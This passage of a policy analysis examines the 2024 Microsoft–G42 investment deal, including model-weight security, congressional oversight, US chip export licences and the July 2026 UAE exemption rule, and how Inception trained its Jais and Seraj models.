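In the first phase, Microsoft restricted the transfer of sensitive technology. Raimondo stressed that the agreement did not itself permit anyone to transfer AI models or advanced chips. In the second phase, Microsoft could transfer advanced chips and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The companies might later seek to send the technology on to other countries, such as Turkey and Egypt. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that there was no firm timeline and the companies still had to work out how to protect the weights.

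Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, and the weights are hard to protect while the model is in use. Engineers can encrypt them on a disk or as they travel over a network, but the system has to decrypt them before the chips can compute an answer. A thief with access to the machine at that moment could copy them. Smith said that promising ways to keep weights encrypted during use were at least a year away.

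Microsoft considered an alternative called a "vault within a vault", which would physically separate the part of a data centre that held the chips and model weights, and let few people in. This would help against a technician trying to tamper with a server or carry off a drive, but much less against hackers coming in over the network or someone with permission to enter. CSIS cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting weights would take much stronger security than AI companies and cloud providers had at the time, in the United States as well as the UAE.

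The legal protection was also limited. The US already required licences for the chips, but in May 2024 no regulation restricted the export of AI models. Microsoft still expected to need the Commerce Department's approval for phase two. Smith called the approval provisions "informal" and said that with Raimondo "one knows pretty clearly whether she approves or rejects something". Such an understanding depends on who is in office, and Raimondo left in January 2025.

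Neither company appears to have announced that phase two has begun. In November 2025 Microsoft said it was using chips imported under US licences to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others in its own UAE data centres. Running a model requires loading its weights onto the chips, so valuable weights are probably already in the country. But Microsoft holds them, and phase two was about transferring such technology to G42.

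### What Congress asked for

Some members of Congress thought the deal was moving too fast. In May 2024 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained to Reuters that the executive branch had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing. On 10 July he and John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, that negotiations on phase two were under way (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024).

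The chairmen supported working with Microsoft, mentioned "numerous productive conversations" with the company, and did not oppose the partnership itself. But they wanted "significantly more robust national security guardrails" for phase two. They also wrote that G42 and its affiliates still had ties to Chinese-linked entities, including some working to evade US sanctions. They gave no source for this claim, so it adds little to the public evidence.

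The chairmen mainly wanted the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint analyses for the US intelligence agencies, to formally assess G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and military, and the risk that American hardware or know-how would reach China through the partnership. They wanted the results before "any technology, services, or research" went to G42. Taken literally, this would have held up ordinary cloud services as well as phase two. They also asked for a briefing on the intelligence and the safeguards before the administration approved phase two, and for a say in the rules on which countries could receive chips and model weights.

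Microsoft, G42 and the Commerce Department do not seem to have answered the letter in public. Their earlier statements to Reuters, in May, address only part of it. The Commerce Department said that export controls, including any it adopted later, would govern transfers. Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, said the company had made a commercial decision to work with American firms and would follow the rules that came with it. Microsoft said it welcomed a debate about new laws, and that the deal required G42 to comply with US regulations as they changed. That requirement is a concession, because Washington can tighten G42's obligations without asking the companies to renegotiate. But none of the three offered an independent assessment of G42.

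In its November 2025 statement, Microsoft said it had consulted members of Congress and staff from both parties and both houses while drafting the agreement, and had changed the text in response to their suggestions. This fits the chairmen's remark about productive conversations, though their complaint was more about the administration than about Microsoft. Microsoft did not say what it had changed. The companies signed the agreement in April 2024, so the changes may well have been made before the July letter and not in response to it.

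It is not publicly known whether the National Intelligence Council wrote the assessment. It would normally be classified, so the lack of a public record is only weak evidence that it was never written. In late 2024, according to CSIS, the US government reportedly approved exports of Nvidia chips to a Microsoft-run site in the UAE. The chairmen may have received the assessment privately by then, or the administration may have approved the exports without one.

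## Did the deal give G42 and Inception more chips and cloud?

G42 can get far more American chips than it could in April 2024, mostly because of agreements the US and UAE governments made in 2025 and 2026. The Microsoft deal did more to increase the supply of chips that Microsoft owns in the UAE, which G42 uses as a customer. As far as outsiders can tell, Inception got little computing power from the deal. It trained the first two generations of Jais almost entirely on machines from Cerebras, an American chip maker. Microsoft also gave Inception a place to sell Jais and, in 2026, an OpenAI model to adapt.

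### Microsoft's chips in the UAE

In November 2025 Microsoft disclosed how much computing power it was licensed to ship to the UAE. Under the Biden administration it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there, in a mix of A100s and newer H100s and H200s. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed it to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in the form of much faster GB300s. If Microsoft shipped all of these, it would have the equivalent of 81,900 A100s in the country, about 3.8 times what it had accumulated under Biden.

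The licences cover far fewer than 60,400 chips, although some news reports treated that figure as a chip count. The figure is in A100 equivalents, and one GB300 does the work of several A100s. Microsoft did not publish its conversion rate. By Nvidia's specifications for 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, one GB300 processor is about eight times as fast as an A100, so the licences would cover roughly 7,500 GB300 processors.

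The chips are part of a programme on which Microsoft expects to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE from 2023 to the end of 2029. Microsoft said its spending to the end of 2025 would come to just over $7.3 billion: $1.5 billion for the G42 shares, more than $4.6 billion for data centres, and more than $1.2 billion for operating expenses and the cost of goods sold. It planned to spend a further $7.9 billion from 2026, including more than $5.5 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure. About a tenth of the total bought shares in G42, and about two-thirds pays for infrastructure that Microsoft will own. Most of the rest covers ordinary business costs, which companies don't usually call investment.

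G42 shares this capacity with Microsoft's Copilot applications and with other customers, and neither company has said how much of it G42 gets. Microsoft said its problem in the UAE was keeping up with demand, so G42 may well be competing with other customers for the same machines.

### The chips G42 may buy

G42 could buy its own chips only if the US government was willing to send them to an Emirati owner. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed an AI and semiconductor cooperation framework that allows up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. That ceiling covers the whole partnership, and G42 still needed permission for its own chips.

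In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips. This is 7% of one year's ceiling, but at roughly eight A100s to one GB300, it equals about 280,000 A100s, more than three times everything Microsoft had disclosed.

Not all of the chips are for G42's own use. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring online 200 megawatts of Stargate, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. TNW describes Stargate as OpenAI's site. G42 can profit from supplying a cluster to OpenAI even if G42's own model developers get no more time on the chips.

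The Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to the authorisation but does not appear to have published them in detail. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing that G42 had since agreed to build a "common operating picture" of its data centres. American officials could use it to check for uses of G42's clusters that broke US export rules.

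This could help guard against the remote use by Chinese customers that worried Congress in 2024, but it would help less if those customers rented the chips through a front company. TNW writes that G42 "volunteered to be watched", but "volunteered" seems too generous, because G42 could not buy the chips without Washington's consent.

### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences for some buyers in the UAE. Its Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, moved the country into a more trusted export-control group. BIS had been enforcing its licence requirement for advanced chips only against certain country groups and companies with Chinese or similar parents. Moving the UAE would therefore have opened the whole country to chip sales without licences, so BIS kept the requirement there and exempted a list of approved entities.

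The list covers UAE government agencies, G42 (including G42 Cloud), Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. It does not cover Emirati state-owned companies. An exporter can ship without a licence only if the final recipient and all end users are on the list. BIS's other restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply.

Because Microsoft is on the list, the 60,400 figure probably stopped mattering as a limit about ten months after the government approved it. Microsoft's exemption has no end date and covers its subsidiaries. The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and it covers only chips and related computing equipment. The American companies can also receive other controlled goods without a licence, such as thermal cameras for guarding data centres.

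Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and defended the rule as good for AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

### Becoming an American company

BIS expects G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline. If they don't, they must apply to keep their approved status. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser, and BIS has another five days to notify the applicant. G42 would have to apply by about the beginning of March to be sure of an answer before the exemption lapses.

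If G42 missed the deadline, it could still seek ordinary licences and would presumably keep the chips it already had. But it would have to ask for permission again, which is a poor basis for financing the 5-gigawatt campus it is building in Abu Dhabi.

BIS did not define "U.S. companies" in the rule. It calls the American firms "U.S.-headquartered", so moving a head office to the United States might be enough. BIS might instead require American ownership or incorporation in the United States. The difference matters to Sheikh Tahnoon, who could move a head office to Virginia without giving up control.

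In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *Wall Street Journal: G42 considers selling shares to American investors* (2026). On 3 September Cailian Press's *Abu Dhabi AI company G42 said to consider raising billions of dollars* (2026) described exploratory talks with potential investors. New investment would not necessarily change G42's nationality, since BIS still classed it as an Emirati company even though Microsoft and Silver Lake own shares in it.

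That September, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. TNW's summary also mentions the option of setting up a new entity in the United States. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said nobody had made a final decision. A G42 representative declined to comment on confidential discussions. No sale or restructuring appears to have become public by early December 2026.

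Creating a new American company to hold the chips looks easier than selling a majority stake in G42, because the rest of G42 could stay in Emirati hands. A majority sale would put the UAE's leading AI company, whose chairman is the president's brother, under foreign control. The US government would have to decide whether the new company was American in more than name, and BIS has not publicly indicated how it would judge that.

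### The machines that trained Jais

Inception also had access to computing power separate from the Microsoft deal. Cerebras sells computers built around very large processors, each cut from a whole silicon wafer. In 2023 it and G42 began building a series of supercomputers called Condor Galaxy, the first two in California. Chips that stay in California do not need an export licence, so Inception could train models on them while BIS was restricting shipments to the Gulf.

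The first Jais came out in 2023, before the Microsoft investment. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, credited Condor Galaxy 1 in the launch announcement, MBZUAI's *Meet “Jais”, The World’s Most Advanced Arabic Large Language Model*. (MBZUAI is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which helped develop the model.)

The three partners released Jais 2, with 70 billion parameters, on 9 December 2025 (MBZUAI, 2025). By then the Microsoft partnership was 20 months old, but the developers still used Condor Galaxy 1 and 2, according to the model cards in *Jais 2* (2026). They trained the model almost entirely on Cerebras hardware (Khaleej Times' *UAE launches largest Arabic AI model; here's what Jais 2 can do* reported "entirely"), but ran the last stage, a form of reinforcement learning, on Nvidia A100s and H100s, and it is unclear whose these were.

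With Jais 3 the developers moved mostly to Nvidia. Arafa (2026), in *Talking your language*, reported its launch in October 2026 and named MBZUAI and Inception as the developers. They did not train the six models from scratch. They started from K2 Horizon, a set of open models that MBZUAI had already trained, and continued the training on a mixture that was mostly Arabic. *Jais 3* (2026) gives the hardware and machine time for the main part of that training:

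| Jais 3 model (parameters) | Hardware | Machine time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | Nvidia H100 | 1,800 GPU-hours |
| 3.7 billion | Cerebras CS-2 | 3,300 system-hours |
| 7 billion | Cerebras CS-2 | 4,700 system-hours |
| 32 billion | Nvidia H200 | Not logged |
| 36 billion | Nvidia H200 | 10,900 GPU-hours |
| 375 billion | Nvidia H200 | 76,900 GPU-hours |

Cerebras hours and Nvidia GPU hours are not comparable, because a Cerebras system is far larger than a single GPU. Still, the developers used Cerebras for only two of the smaller models. MBZUAI had also used H200s for the underlying K2 Horizon models, described in *K2-Horizon* (2026).

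It is not clear who owned the Nvidia machines or where they were located. MBZUAI probably ran them, because the team used MBZUAI's in-house training software. Microsoft, G42 or another cloud company could have supplied them, but there is no public evidence that Microsoft did. So Microsoft contributed nothing to the first Jais and apparently very little to Jais 2, but its contribution to Jais 3, if any, is unknown.

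The amount of computing was small, since a thousand H200s could do 76,900 GPU-hours of work in just over three days. Most of the effort had gone into K2 Horizon. MBZUAI first trained the largest K2 Horizon model on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 75 times as many as in the main Jais stage. Jais 3 needed good access to Nvidia chips for a short time, but far fewer chips than the 35,000 GB300s that G42 could buy.

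### What Azure added

Microsoft announced alongside its investment that it would add Jais to the Azure catalogue, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented Jais 30B Chat at the Build conference in 2024, according to Middle East News 247's *Core42’s Latest Arabic Large Language Model Now Available on Microsoft Azure* (2024). Azure customers get it as a hosted service, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Transforming GenAI Accessibility for the Arabic-Speaking World* explains, so they do not have to set up their own machines. This makes Jais easier to buy but does not give Inception computing power to train models. Anyone could already download Jais models, and the companies do not seem to have published how many customers pay for the Azure version.

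G42 promised in 2024 to move its own systems to Azure, but it is unclear how far it has done so. TNW says in passing that G42 "moved workloads onto Azure" but gives no amounts. Neither G42 nor Microsoft appears to have announced that the migration is complete.

Inception's clearest benefit came on 2 July 2026, when it launched Seraj, an Arabic model for businesses and government (Aletihad's *Inception42 launches Seraj to advance Arabic AI for government, enterprise applications* (2026)). Inception developed Seraj with Microsoft by training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on selected Arabic data, and sells it through Compass, Core42's AI platform, according to Middle East AI News' *Inception42 advances Arabic AI for enterprise with Seraj*. OpenAI does not publish GPT-4.1's weights, so Inception could not have downloaded the model to train it, as it could with an open one. There is no public sign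 that G42 received the weights, a transfer that would have been a step towards phase two of the Microsoft deal.

Inception now also works with OpenAI without Microsoft as a named partner. In November 2026, G42 and OpenAI signed an agreement with ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. Inception will connect OpenAI's models to ADNOC's data, according to Nawfal (2026), *Inception42's chief executive: the UAE's AI experience offers lessons*. Adapting American models for Emirati customers may be a better business than Jais, but it leaves Inception dependent on companies that can withdraw the models.

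### Whether the 2026 rule covers Inception

BIS did not put Inception on its list of approved entities. It extended approval automatically to the subsidiaries of American companies, but not to G42's subsidiaries. It also named G42 Cloud and Core42, which would have been unnecessary if every G42 company qualified. Exporters should therefore assume that they need a licence to ship advanced chips to Inception.

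It is harder to tell whether Inception must be approved to use Core42's chips over the cloud. All end users must be approved, and in everyday language Inception would be one. But US export regulations define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item, and a cloud customer never receives the chip. If cloud customers counted as end users, Core42 could not use these chips to serve any customer outside the approved list, such as a bank. That would make the exemption almost useless to a cloud company, so BIS probably did not intend that reading. But the rule does not settle the point, and a cautious exporter would ask before shipping.

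Under the Federal Register text, Inception could apply for approval in its own name. It would also qualify as a subsidiary if G42 became a US-headquartered company and BIS moved G42 to the American list. In the meantime, Inception can keep using machines outside the UAE.

### How much credit the 2024 deal deserves

The deal is most likely to have helped with Microsoft's first 21,500 A100-equivalents. Microsoft attributes the licences for those chips largely to its work on meeting the government's security conditions, and the assurance agreement with G42 covered many of the same subjects. But Microsoft also calls itself "one of the few companies" to get licences for the UAE under Biden, so others evidently got them too, presumably without buying part of G42. Microsoft's spending programme had also begun in 2023, before the deal. The deal probably made the licences easier to get, but it may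 not have been necessary.

The September 2025 licences are harder to attribute to the deal. A different administration granted them under new safeguards, four months after the framework. Microsoft had a compliance record in the UAE by then, which must have helped somewhat.

The best comparison for G42's own 35,000 chips is Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. The Commerce Department gave Humain the same allowance at the same time, although it had no comparable deal with Microsoft. This suggests that relations between governments mattered more than the Microsoft deal. The UAE had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Democrats at the February hearing raised another possible influence. Months before the chip approvals, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture. Helberg rejected the suggestion,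 saying that the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway. According to TNW, there has been no finding of improper conduct.

Dropping Chinese suppliers probably helped G42. Helberg told the hearing that G42 had cut its Chinese ties, to the best of his knowledge, after thorough due diligence. But G42 had reached its understanding with BIS in 2023, before Microsoft invested, so this is stronger evidence that the divestment helped than that the Microsoft deal did.

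The 2024 deal contributed least to the 2026 exemption. BIS justified the exemption by the UAE's defence ties, its investments and its help in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported the same reasons. BIS did not cite Microsoft's stake in G42 or the divestment as a reason. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the exemption as a reward for wartime help, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon had approached the White House directly after the war began. The deal may have helped G42 look like a safe recipient, but the war explains the timing much better.
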